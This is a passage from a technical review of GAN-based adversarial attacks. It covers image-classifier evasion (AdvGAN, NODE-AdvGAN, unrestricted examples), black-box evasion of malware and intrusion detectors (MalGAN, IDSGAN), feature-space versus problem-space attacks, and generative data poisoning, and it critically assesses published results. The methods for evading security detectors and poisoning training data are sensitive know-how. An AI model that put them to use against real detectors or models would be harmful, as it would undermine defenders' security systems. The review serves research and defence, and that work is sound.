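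AdvGAN had a higher success rate than both FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack in 14 of the 15 combinations of architecture and defence. The exception was an MNIST network trained on iterative examples, which FGSM fooled 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%. But all three attacks failed on most images, so the results support adversarial training more than they support AdvGAN.

Some of the apparent successes on CIFAR-10 may not have come from the attack. All three attacks did best there against the model trained on iterative examples, which should have been the hardest to fool. Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on ordinary images, and the paper does not report the defended models' accuracy without an attack. If any wrong answer counted as a success, the 29.5% includes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

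The attacker in these tests also did not know about the defence. The experimenters trained the generator against an undefended model, then tested its output on a defended model with the same architecture. The paper presents this as a weaker threat model and argues that an attack which still works under it must be robust. The results also indicate how much less often a semi-whitebox attack succeeds after the owner retrains the model adversarially. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, a Wide ResNet, the success rate fell from 99.3% to between 13.9% and 20.8%.

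A better test of an informed attacker was the MNIST challenge, in which researchers attacked a publicly available, adversarially trained network. The score is the network's accuracy under attack, so lower is better for the attacker. FGSM left it at 95.2% or higher, the Carlini-Wagner attack at 91.7%, and AdvGAN at 88.93%. The network classifies 98.4% of unaltered images correctly, so AdvGAN added about 9.5 percentage points of error. This was a good score, but not much better than those of other attacks. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gave 10.4% as the best public attack success rate on the same network. Even with the network's weights available, attacks within the perturbation budget failed on almost nine images in ten.

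### Successors to AdvGAN

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) give the generator random noise and the features that the victim's last convolutional layer computes from the image, instead of the image itself. The generator outputs the whole altered image. They argue that these features are easier to disturb than pixels. Against undefended models, AdvGAN's attack success rate was already high, so the improvement was small, from 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST, and from 94.7% to 97.2% and 99.3% to 99.92% on two CIFAR-10 networks.

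The reported gains were larger against defended models, with success rates of up to 43.2%, but the comparison is flawed. Mangla and colleagues appear to have swapped AdvGAN's results for two of the defences, so the 43.2% should be compared with 20.75%, not 13.94%. They also do not report the perturbation budget used in their experiments. Their loss penalises the size of the change but does not cap it, and larger changes would raise the success rate even if the method were no better. The attack also lacks the main advantage of semi-whitebox access, because the attacker needs the victim's layers to compute the features of every new image.

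*NODE-AdvGAN* still takes the image as input but builds the change gradually. Its generator applies one small network five times, adjusting the image slightly on each pass. This resembles an iterative attack, except that the generator learns the steps instead of deriving them from the victim's gradient. The experiments compared it with AdvGAN and four gradient attacks, all with a cap of 15 levels out of 255. MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM are versions of I-FGSM that carry some of each step's direction into the next. The table gives the results against undefended CIFAR-10 models. Similarity is a standard measure of how closely the altered image matches the original, where 1 means identical.

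| Attack | Success on VGG16 | Success on ResNet34 | Success on DenseNet121 | Similarity (VGG16) | Time for 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% | 0.805 | 2.60 s |
| I-FGSM | 90.5% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 0.942 | 17.10 s |
| MI-FGSM | 81.9% | 85.9% | 63.2% | 0.856 | 17.19 s |
| NI-FGSM | 90.3% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 0.850 | 17.28 s |
| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 0.824 | 0.12 s |
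| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 0.861 | 1.08 s |

The generators succeed most often on two of the three victim models, but NI-FGSM beats both by at least eight points on ResNet34. *NODE-AdvGAN* improves on AdvGAN in both success and similarity, but its claim to better perceptual quality than the baselines does not hold against I-FGSM, whose images stay much closer to the originals than either generator's.

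The iterative attacks also had more room for improvement than the table shows. A generator uses the same weights for every image, while a search can adjust to each image separately. Whenever a generator succeeds within the budget, an adversarial example exists within that budget, and a good enough search would find it. AdvGAN fooled VGG16 97% of the time and I-FGSM did so 90.5% of the time, so the search must have stopped too early or got stuck on some images. The experiments limited it to ten fixed-size steps. More steps or several starting points would probably have narrowed the gap, but would have taken more time.

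### Generators and iterative attacks in 2025 and 2026

Because a search works better than a generator when the attacker has full access to the victim model, recent comparisons mostly focus on how well attacks transfer from a surrogate model to a different victim. A generator might do better here because it trains on many images and may learn changes that do not depend on the details of one image or model.

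*NODE-AdvGAN* gives mixed evidence on whether AdvGAN's examples transfer to other models better than those of iterative attacks. Examples that the original AdvGAN made against ResNet34 fooled the other CIFAR-10 models 81% to 88% of the time, almost the same as NI-FGSM's 82% to 88%. With VGG16 as the surrogate, the result depended on the victim. AdvGAN fooled the closely related VGG19 92.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the best iterative attack. It fooled two ResNet and two DenseNet models 35% to 46% of the time, more often than I-FGSM (27% to 35%) but less often than MI-FGSM (52% to 58%).

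In a version called NODE-AdvGAN-T, the generator trains with a cap of 10 levels and then attacks with a cap of 15. With this change, attacks transferred from VGG16 to the same four models succeeded much more often, between 62% and 77% of the time. This is probably because a tight cap forces the generator to learn the changes that matter most, and these still work when the attacker enlarges them. The same adjustment helped the original AdvGAN.

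However, the experimenters chose the 10-level cap by checking how well examples transferred from VGG16 to three models that were also victims in the final results. The iterative attacks had no such tuning and were fairly old. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, found that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate and transfers worst among the gradient attacks it tested. VMI-FGSM, which stabilises each update by reducing its variance, did better, and MEF, which looks for regions where small further changes barely affect the loss, did best. *NODE-AdvGAN* tested neither. The review also found that several newer attacks fail to beat VMI-FGSM, which it takes as a sign of unfair comparisons in the field. It reports the same pattern for other kinds of transfer attack.

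Targeted transfer is harder because the other model has to output the specific wrong class the attacker chose. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compared two generative methods designed for it, TTP and C-GSP, with simple iterative attacks followed by a fine-tuning stage. With ResNet50 as the surrogate and ten target classes, the iterative attacks transferred about as well as the generators, and better when the victim was DenseNet121 or VGG16. The generators also lost much more of their success than the iterative attacks did when the cap was lowered from 16 levels to 8. According to the paper, this is because the generators rely on semantic patterns (recognisable features instead of fine noise), which need larger changes to the image.

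Such generators can require a lot of computation. TTP trains one for each combination of target class and surrogate model, so a full test with 1,000 classes and four surrogates would take 4,000 generators. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calls this prohibitive and instead uses ten generators released by TTP's creators. C-GSP reduces the number needed by training one generator for several targets. An iterative attack can switch to a new target without training.

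Both papers propose their own iterative method, so neither is a neutral source. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) is more favourable to generators, describing generative perturbations as generally smaller, more successful and more transferable. But this description comes from its summary of earlier literature, much of which used the weak iterative baselines that the 2026 benchmark criticises. The evidence that generators transfer better is therefore weaker than it looks. The argument that generators need more computation is firmer, at least when the attacker wants many target classes, because it depends on how the methods work and not on how well they were tuned.

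### Changing only part of the scene

All these attacks assume that the attacker can edit the image itself, which someone standing in front of a face-recognition camera cannot do. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to design eyeglass frames that the attacker can print and wear. The attacker has full access to the victim model, which receives images of the wearer's face with the frames on. The attack term rewards the generator when the model fails to recognise the wearer or identifies them as another person chosen by the attacker.

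A cap on pixel changes would be little use here, because the frames have to look different from the face behind them. The frames must avoid looking suspicious to onlookers, and Sharif and colleagues had no formula for that. They tried starting from plain colours and adjusting them, and evolving symmetrical patterns, with limited success. Smooth colour transitions fooled the model somewhat better, but people could still tell the patterns from real eyeglass designs. The discriminator solved the problem by learning from examples of real frames. The case for using a GAN is therefore stronger here than in AdvGAN, where the attacker can directly measure the distance from the original image.

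On average, the generated eyeglass frames succeeded in about 70% of impersonation attempts, compared with 31% for the group's earlier method, which optimised each pattern under hand-written rules. The generator can also account for changes in lighting and produce many different designs, so a defender cannot rely on looking for one known pattern. The correct label is always clear because the glasses do not change the wearer's identity.

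### Images with no original

Song and colleagues removed the original image altogether. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image on which the classifier disagrees with people. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $o(x)$ is the answer a person would give, the condition is just

$$f(x) \neq o(x).$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples have no perturbation budget because there is no original input to measure a change from. A new picture of a stop sign with different lettering would count if people still recognised it and the classifier did not. Every ordinary classification mistake would also count, so any imperfect classifier has unrestricted adversarial examples. The question is whether an attacker can find them easily.

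To look for them, Song and colleagues trained a conditional GAN in the normal way, with no attack term. They used an AC-GAN, which adds an auxiliary classifier $c$ that learns to recognise the label of each image. With the generator $g$ finished, they searched its latent space, meaning the possible values of its noise input $z$. The search minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid x') \;-\; b \log c(s \mid x') \;+\; a \cdot \text{drift}(z), \qquad \text{where } x' = g(z, s).$$

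The search starts from random noise $z$ and uses the generator to produce an image $x'$ of the class $s$, such as a 3. The first part rewards a high probability $f(t \mid x')$, which the victim assigns to the wrong class $t$, such as an 8. The second part rewards an image that the auxiliary classifier still classifies as a 3. The drift measures how far the entries of $z$ have moved on average from their starting values, beyond a small allowance for each. It resembles AdvGAN's hinge but applies to the noise instead of the pixels. It keeps each search near its own starting point, and without it every search might end at the same image. The constants $a$ and $b$ are weights.

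This method is slower than AdvGAN because each example needs its own search. However, it lets the attacker change the shape of the digit or face, which defences against small pixel changes were not designed to handle.

The auxiliary classifier is a weak substitute for human judgment. Song and colleagues assume that its mistakes are largely unrelated to the victim's, but a search can find images that both networks misclassify in the ways the attack requires. *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that an image the auxiliary classifier labels correctly may still look unrealistic to people. Song and colleagues therefore showed every image to five online workers, who could answer that it belonged to no class, and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

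The attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time against two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given share of images, no change within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. For the stronger classifier, the proof implied that attacks changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could succeed on no more than 5.8% of images.

The 5.8% is a share of existing test images, while the 88.8% is a share of generated images that had already fooled the classifier, and it measures how often people agreed that these showed the intended digit. The attack failed when the search produced an image that no longer showed that digit. This happened often with the digit 1, for which the success rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%. Song and colleagues say that the result does not break the defence, whose guarantee never covered completely new images.

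The same reservation applies to their results against adversarially trained models. Their attack succeeded 85.2% of the time on the network from the MNIST challenge, compared with 10.4% for pixel attacks within the budget. The corresponding rates were 84.2% and 59.9% on a classifier of house-number photographs, and 91.1% and 20.5% on one that labels faces as male or female. The comparison does show that robustness to small changes gives little protection against larger ones that keep the meaning of the image.

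A pixel attack with a large enough perturbation budget can also reach high success rates, but its changes become obvious. Song and colleagues raised the budget of an iterative attack until it fooled the certified classifiers about as often as their own method did. When people saw an adversarial image beside an ordinary one, they identified the pixel attack's image 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other. For the unrestricted examples produced by Song and colleagues' method, the figures were 76.8% and 78.2%, which are lower but still above the 50% expected from guessing.

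Most of the images did not fool other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested several on the images that had fooled the MNIST challenge network and that people had labelled as intended. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training classified 95.1% of them correctly, an ordinary ResNet 92.7%, and the certified classifiers 77.1% and 84.3%. These results suggest that the search had mainly found errors peculiar to the challenge network, and they also support the human labels. Adding a small amount of optimised noise to the images reduced the accuracy of most of the models, to 73.8% for the ordinary ResNet and 63.0% for the stronger certified classifier.

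### When a small latent change alters the true label

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, also searched a GAN's latent space, but they began with an original image $x$. They trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to find the noise that would make the generator reproduce a given image. The attack then looks for the nearest noise vector whose image receives a different answer:

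$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The adversarial example is $G(z^*)$. The search tries random points near $I(x)$ and needs only the victim model's outputs, so it works on models without gradients. A version that starts with a wide search and repeatedly narrows it takes about a quarter of the time.

The method of Zhao and colleagues again measures the size of the change, but as a distance in the latent space, and its formula does not include the true label. The search stops when the classifier's prediction changes, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. Zhao and colleagues assume that a small latent change preserves the true class, and acknowledge that this sometimes fails.

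Their pictures of churches and towers show why it can fail. To change a classifier's label from church to tower, the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. If the picture now contains a tower, the new label may be correct. The classifier was only 71.3% accurate to begin with, which makes a changed label even harder to interpret.

The problem grows as the victim model becomes more accurate, because the search has to move further in latent space to change the model's prediction. On MNIST, the average latent distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.5% accuracy and 1.61 for a neural network with 98.7% accuracy. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people thought 88% of the images made against the random forest looked handwritten, but only 71% of those made against the neural network.

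Zhao and colleagues got the same result with sentences when they used a latent space learned from text to attack models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For the most accurate model, people found 78% of the altered sentences grammatical, but only 58% similar to the original. This pilot was even smaller, with 20 sentence pairs and four responses to each question. An altered sentence with a different meaning may have a different correct answer, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that the classifier made an error.

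A better image generator can make the results more realistic. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) used StyleGAN2, a GAN known for high-quality images, for a similar latent search. Zhao and colleagues suggest other types of generator that could replace their GAN. A diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise over many steps, could also be used, but each attempt would be slower than a GAN's single pass unless the attacker could cut the number of steps. Human judges would still need to check the images, however realistic, because a convincing picture of a tower is not an adversarial example of a church.

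## Evasion of a model that can only be queried

An attacker who can query a model but not inspect it lacks the gradient that trains a generator. If $w$ stands for the generator's weights, $x'$ for the altered input and $\ell(x')$ for the attack term, the chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_w \ell = \left(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial w}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} \ell.$$

The attacker can always compute the first factor, which depends only on the generator, but the second depends on the victim's weights, which the attacker cannot see. The attacker could estimate the second factor by changing each pixel slightly in turn, as the direct poisoning method did, but even one MNIST image would take hundreds of queries per update. If the victim returns only labels, the estimate is usually zero, because a tiny change rarely alters the label. The estimate is also usually zero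 for decision trees, even when they return scores, because their scores change in jumps.

An attacker who can only query the victim can send it inputs, train a surrogate neural network to give the same outputs, and backpropagate through the surrogate instead. The victim doesn't have to be a neural network. But the generator learns from the surrogate's gradients as well as its outputs, and two models that agree on every ordinary image can have quite different gradients.

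### Training the surrogate once or continually

Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* compares two forms of it. In static distillation, the attacker trains the surrogate $f$ once, on the victim $b$'s answers to ordinary images:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x), b(x))\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the two models' outputs. The surrogate then takes the victim's place in AdvGAN's loss, and the generator trains without any more queries.

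Dynamic distillation alternates between the two networks. The generator trains against the current surrogate, then the attacker queries the victim on the generator's latest output and updates the surrogate on both kinds of image:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[H(f(x), b(x)) + H\big(f(x+G(x)),\, b(x+G(x))\big)\big].$$

The second method did better on all five victim models, by very different amounts.

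| Victim model | Static | Dynamic | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A (MNIST) | 30.7% | 93.4% | 62.7 |
| Model B (MNIST) | 66.6% | 90.1% | 23.5 |
| Model C (MNIST) | 87.3% | 94.0% | 6.7 |
| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 10.3% | 78.5% | 68.2 |
| Wide ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 13.3% | 81.8% | 68.5 |

The static surrogate is trained only on the victim's outputs for ordinary images, which don't show how the victim classifies the generator's unusual ones. The generator is trained to produce images that the surrogate misclassifies, and its reward is the same whether or not the victim shares the error. More training makes it better at finding both kinds of error. With dynamic distillation, the next round of queries exposes the errors that only the surrogate makes, and retraining removes them. The surrogate needs to match the victim only on ordinary images and on images like those the generator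 currently produces.

This also explains why Model C gained so little. The surrogate used Model C's architecture, so it probably shared many of Model C's errors from the start. The paper assumes an attacker with no prior knowledge of the victim, but for this model the attacker in effect knew the architecture. Three MNIST networks are too few to show that architecture was the whole reason.

The two static results on CIFAR-10 may be even weaker than they look. The attacks were targeted and the dataset has ten classes, so if the test images included some already in the target class, an attack that changed nothing would have succeeded about 10% of the time.

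The AdvGAN paper claims that its black-box attack does not depend on transferability. That seems too strong, because the generator still trains on the surrogate's gradients and its examples have to work on a different model. Dynamic distillation makes the transfer easier by keeping the two models close on the examples the generator produces. With it, the attack got most of the way to the semi-whitebox success rates of 94.7% and 99.3% on CIFAR-10.

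The black-box version of AdvGAN, like the semi-whitebox one, had little success against defended models. Examples made by querying Model B succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time on adversarially trained versions of it, compared with 2.4% to 3.5% for FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack. But those two attacks made their examples on Model A and never queried the victim, so part of AdvGAN's lead comes from better access. Oddly, AdvGAN did worse with Model B's own gradients (5.8% to 7.2%), which may be because the examples made through the surrogate were less closely fitted to the undefended model's weights. On CIFAR-10, though, the black-box rates were slightly lower than the semi-whitebox ones. In the MNIST challenge, the black-box attack reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%, about 5.6 percentage points below its accuracy on unaltered images.

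### MalGAN

Hu and Tan (2017) applied the same idea earlier to malware detectors in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. They represent a program as a list of 160 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function, such as the one that writes to a file. Their attacker knows which functions the detector checks for and can see its verdicts, but knows nothing else about it.

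MalGAN's generator takes a malware vector $m$ and ten random numbers $z$, and outputs 160 values $o$ between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 become ones, and the adversarial vector has a one wherever either the original or the generator's output has one. The generator can therefore add features but never remove them, because a program that loses a function it needs may stop working. Rounding would block the gradient, so during training the generator uses the unrounded version:

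$$G(m, z) = \max(m, o).$$

Where $m$ already has a one, the generator's output makes no difference and no gradient flows. Only the empty positions teach the generator anything.

The second network, $D$, outputs the probability that a vector is malware. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in B_{\text{benign}}} \log(1 - D(x)) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in B_{\text{malware}}} \log D(x).$$

This has the form of an ordinary discriminator's loss, except that the victim detector labels the examples. $B_{\text{benign}}$ contains everything the detector passed as harmless, including any generated malware that evaded it, and $B_{\text{malware}}$ contains everything it flagged. $D$ is a surrogate for the detector, and MalGAN trains it much as dynamic distillation does. The generator minimises $\mathbb{E}[\log D(G(m,z))]$.

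AdvGAN's black-box attack uses a discriminator and a surrogate, while MalGAN uses only a surrogate, $D$. MalGAN's loss therefore has no realism term and does not limit how many features the generator adds. The generator and $D$ also do not compete as the networks in an ordinary GAN do. When a generated example evades the detector, $D$ learns to label it benign too, whereas an ordinary discriminator would still learn to identify it as generated.

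Hu and Tan tested this on 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, with six kinds of detector. The detectors caught between 92% and 96% of the original malware in the test set. After MalGAN altered the vectors, a random forest (which combines the outputs of many decision trees) caught 0.19%, a single decision tree caught 0.16%, and the other four caught none. When the attacker and the detector had separate training data, the highest detection rate was 2.11%.

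A second experiment supports the explanation given above for AdvGAN's static results. Hu and Tan trained a surrogate once to imitate the random forest, then used an older gradient attack that adds one feature at a time. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. Retraining the surrogate on the altered examples wasn't enough by itself, since it lowered detection to 46.18% on the training set but only to 90.12% on the test set. Hu and Tan attribute MalGAN's better results to its neural network's ability to make more complex changes. Another reason may be that the older attack stops altering a program once it is classified as benign, which leaves it close to the boundary, whereas nothing makes MalGAN stop adding features.

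The lack of a realism term became a weakness when Hu and Tan retrained the random forest on MalGAN's output. The forest then detected every adversarial example, including those in the test set, so the altered vectors must have been easy to tell from those of harmless programs. Retraining MalGAN against the new detector brought detection back to zero within one pass through the data. The same thing happened in each of ten rounds. Hu and Tan conclude that defenders would always be behind, though their attacker could query each new detector without limit.

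MalGAN uses a large number of queries. It trained on about 108,000 programs, including some 32,000 malware programs, and the random forest's detection rate approached zero around the fortieth pass. If each pass sent the altered vector of every malware program to the detector once, training to that point took about 1.3 million queries.

*Mal-D2GAN* (2025), a successor to MalGAN, uses two detectors instead of one but keeps the 160-entry vector and the rule that features may only be added.

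### IDSGAN

Network intrusion detectors classify traffic rather than programs. In *IDSGAN*, Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) attacked seven such detectors using NSL-KDD, a standard dataset that describes each connection with 41 features. These include properties of the connection itself, such as its protocol, as well as descriptions of its content and counts of recent connections to the same destination or service.

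IDSGAN's second network plays the same part as MalGAN's. It learns from the detector's verdicts on normal traffic and on the generator's output, and does not judge realism. The design follows the Wasserstein GAN, a variant that trains more stably because the discriminator outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{normal}}}[D(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \in B_{\text{attack}}}[D(s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}[D(G(m, z))].$$

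$B_{\text{normal}}$ and $B_{\text{attack}}$ are again defined by the detector's labels. Minimising the first loss gives high scores to traffic that the detector flags, and the generator is then trained to produce traffic that scores low.

To keep each type of attack working, Lin and colleagues bar the generator from changing that type's functional features but let it change the rest. For denial of service, which floods a machine until it cannot serve its users, the functional features are those of the connection itself and the counts over the past two seconds. With only these held fixed, detection rates fell from 73–85% to at most 1.56%.

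The result depended heavily on how much the generator could change. When the experimenters held twelve more features fixed, detection of denial-of-service traffic ranged from 0.6% to 71.0%, depending on the detector. The highest rate came from a nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each record with the most similar ones it has stored. It had caught 77.2% of the original records. The paper also reports near-zero detection for attacks that try to gain access to a machine, but the detectors had caught at most 12.7% of those before IDSGAN altered them.

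Holding functional features fixed doesn't guarantee that the altered record could occur in real traffic. The generator keeps the two-second counts fixed but may change similar counts taken over the last 100 connections. In real traffic, both sets describe the same flood, so they should rise and fall together. Lin and colleagues say they did not implement the attack on raw traffic, and they present it as an academic discussion.

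### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) describe this difficulty in general terms in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, and the feature space contains the vectors that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns each object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. An attack in feature space finds a change $\delta$ that makes the model misclassify $x + \delta$, but the attacker then needs an object whose vector is $x + \delta$.

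This is easy for images, because the vector is the picture. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an attacker can change every pixel and still have a valid picture, but replacing a program's call to write a file with a call to read one changes what the program does. It is also unclear what would count as a small change to a program, since no system function is nearly the same as another the way dark brown is nearly black.

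For software, $\varphi$ usually has no inverse and no gradient. Many programs share one vector, and some vectors belong to no program at all. An attacker who alters a real program to get one feature often changes others too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If $\eta$ stands for them, the altered program $z'$ has the vector

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

and $\eta$ may undo the evasion that $\delta$ achieved.

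They list four constraints that an attack on real objects has to meet. The attacker must be able to make the change. The object must still do what it did before. No general procedure can decide this for programs, so in practice the changed program has to pass a set of tests. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive processing unrelated to machine learning, such as the removal of unused code.

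MalGAN's rule against removing features partly addresses the second constraint but none of the other three. *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) notes that MalGAN included no method for converting its vectors back into programs. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, call this conversion the critical challenge for attacks on features.

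MalGAN and IDSGAN send altered vectors to the detector throughout training, but a deployed detector accepts files or traffic. A real attacker would have to build a working file or produce working traffic for each query just to get the answers that train the surrogate. When the target is a network detector, the attacker may not see those answers at all. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) criticises the common assumption of unrestricted queries and says that building a surrogate is often impractical.

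A detector may also flag every version of a malicious program that still does its job. In that case no attack can succeed, whatever its result in feature space. *Phantomware* (2026) proves that this can happen but does not show how often it does.

### How much success survives

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) says that success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what attackers can achieve. The best measurements of this gap come from Android apps. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) compared their attack with an earlier one, AdvDroidZero. Both attacks alter real apps, and neither uses a GAN. The researchers ran the original and altered apps on a phone and checked whether the altered ones crashed or stopped calling functions that the originals called.

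This test lowered AdvDroidZero's success rate against Drebin, a widely studied detector, from 84% to an estimated 48%, and DroidBreaker's from 94% to 86%. On newer apps, AdvDroidZero's success rate fell from 31% to 18% and DroidBreaker's from 96% to 88%. Weaker tests, such as checking the error logs, would have missed much of the loss. Of 50 apps altered by AdvDroidZero, 42 passed the error-log check, but only 28 still made the expected function calls.

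The estimates multiply each attack's success rate by the share of working apps in a sample of 50. This assumes that apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as apps it catches. Heavier changes probably make an app more likely both to evade detection and to break, in which case the true rates are lower. Scano and colleagues were also comparing a competing method with their own.

Even an attack designed for the problem space can fail there, as Scano and colleagues found when they retested the one that Pierazzi and colleagues had proposed along with their theory. Against Drebin, the original code produced only 4 altered apps out of 100, and none of them ran. After two repairs, every app ran, but at most 38 of 50 kept their behaviour (the paper's table gives 32).

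DroidBreaker is evidence that evading a detector with real objects is not always much harder than evading it with feature vectors. With full access to the detector, it evaded Drebin and a hardened version of Drebin every time, and on average it changed no more features than an idealised attack on feature vectors did. Of the 50 apps tested, 46 kept working. The difference in difficulty seems to depend on how carefully the attack modifies the object, so it cannot be predicted from results in feature space.

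DroidBreaker and AdvDroidZero also needed no surrogate. Each sent at most 40 queries per app. MalGAN's 1.3 million queries average about the same for each of its 32,000 training programs. On these figures, a generator would save queries only if the attacker had tens of thousands of programs.

In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven non-GAN attacks on the network-traffic dataset that IDSGAN used. They discarded every altered record that broke simple rules, such as one whose service does not exist under its protocol. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, and discarding them reduced the measured severity of most attacks by between 52% and 99.8%. Attacks that change only a few features were generally affected least.

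Grini and colleagues list IDSGAN among the studies that often overlook such constraints, but their figures probably don't apply to it. IDSGAN never changes the protocol or service and rounds its two-valued features to 0 or 1, so its records should pass most of these rules. They could still contain counts that contradict one another, which the rules don't appear to check. Only real traffic would show whether an altered record is possible. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri (2026) treats success on altered features in similar experiments as a weakness of the model, not as evidence that an attacker could produce the traffic.

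Later generators address some of these limits. NIDSGAN, which Nassiri describes, preserves the domain's constraints when it generates traffic records, and *NetDiffuser* (2026) enforces them with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, recent attacks that avoid querying the target need training data that resembles the victim's network. Traffic that satisfies every formal constraint can still look wrong. *PLAA* (2026), which alters traffic at the packet level, found cases where the traffic sped up even though the attack it carried depends on being slow.

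## Poisoning with newly generated training points

Unlike an evasion generator, a poisoning generator has to change the victim model's weights, and it can do so only through training examples. The generators described here add new examples to the training set, and with the earliest generators the attacker also chooses the labels.

The oldest attack, from *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks*, starts with a genuine image and a wrong label, such as a 5 labelled 6. An autoencoder alters the image, the victim model takes a training step on the result, and the attacker measures the victim's loss on a set of genuine images. The attacker uses that loss to update the autoencoder and repeats the cycle until the loss stops rising. This requires knowing the victim's architecture and weights. The paper calls the victim the discriminator, but no part of the system checks whether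 the poisoned images look genuine, so the autoencoder's loss has an attack term but no realism term.

The poison reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy from 96.8% to 16.6%, and a CIFAR-10 network's from 71.2% to 20.7%. The attacker injected only one image at a time, but the drop is less alarming than that suggests. In the paper's formula, the victim's training step uses the poisoned image alone, so no genuine examples offset its effect on the weights. According to the paper, regular retraining on a much larger scale could weaken the attack.

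Its best-known result, that the generator was 239 times as fast as the direct gradient method, is a best case from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 genuine images used to measure the damage. The direct method's running time grows with the number of these images, while the generator's hardly changes. With 10 images, the direct method took 4.2 seconds per poisoned MNIST image, compared with 3.8 for the generator, and did more damage, reducing accuracy to 9.7%. On CIFAR-10, the direct method did about as much damage with 10 images as with 1,000, and with 10 the generator was only about 20 times as fast. The largest speed-up on MNIST was 89 times, and the generator did less damage there, leaving accuracy at 16.6% compared with 8.8% for the direct method.

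The poison was also easy to detect. On MNIST, the victim's lowest loss on a poisoned example was clearly above its highest loss on a normal one. A simple loss threshold finds this kind of generated poison, so *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* cannot be right in general that generated poison is much harder to detect than altered training samples.

When the direct method started from random pixels labelled 6, the image gradually became a fuzzy 6. The experimenters had expected the final image to look nothing like a 6. They suggest that the most harmful image may resemble its labelled class in structure but have very different features.

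### pGAN's three networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues criticise the autoencoder for giving the attacker no control over how detectable the poison is. pGAN provides that control by adding a discriminator. Its generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and a label from $Y_p$, the set of classes in which the attacker can place poison. The discriminator $D$ compares the output with genuine examples of the same class. A classifier $C$ stands in for the victim and trains on a mixture of genuine and generated examples.

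The discriminator's objective, $V(D,G)$, is that of a conditional GAN, with the labels restricted to $Y_p$. The classifier's objective is its ordinary training loss $L_C$ with the sign reversed:

$$W(C,G) = -\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[L_C(G(z|Y_p))] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[L_C(x)]\Big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of poison in the classifier's training data, not the realism weight that the letter stood for in the shared objective. The genuine examples in $W$ come from all the classes, while the poison carries only labels from $Y_p$. The full problem is

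$$\min_G \max_{D,C} \; \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha) W(C,G).$$

The classifier maximises $W$ by classifying its training examples correctly, and the generator minimises $W$ by producing poisoning points that the classifier gets wrong. The generator cannot directly affect the loss on genuine examples, because $G$ does not appear in that term.

The attacker uses $\alpha$ to balance harm against stealth. At $\alpha = 1$ the generator is trained as in an ordinary conditional GAN, and its output is not designed to do harm. At $\alpha = 0$ the discriminator has no influence, so the poison can look like anything the generator can produce.

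### How an evasion step becomes poisoning

In the MNIST experiments, each round of training updates the discriminator four times, then the classifier four times, then the generator once. The generator's weights $w$ move down the gradient

$$\nabla_w \frac{1}{m}\sum_{n=1}^{m}\Big[\alpha \log\big(1 - D(G(z_n|Y_p))\big) - (1-\alpha)\,L_C\big(G(z_n|Y_p)\big)\Big],$$

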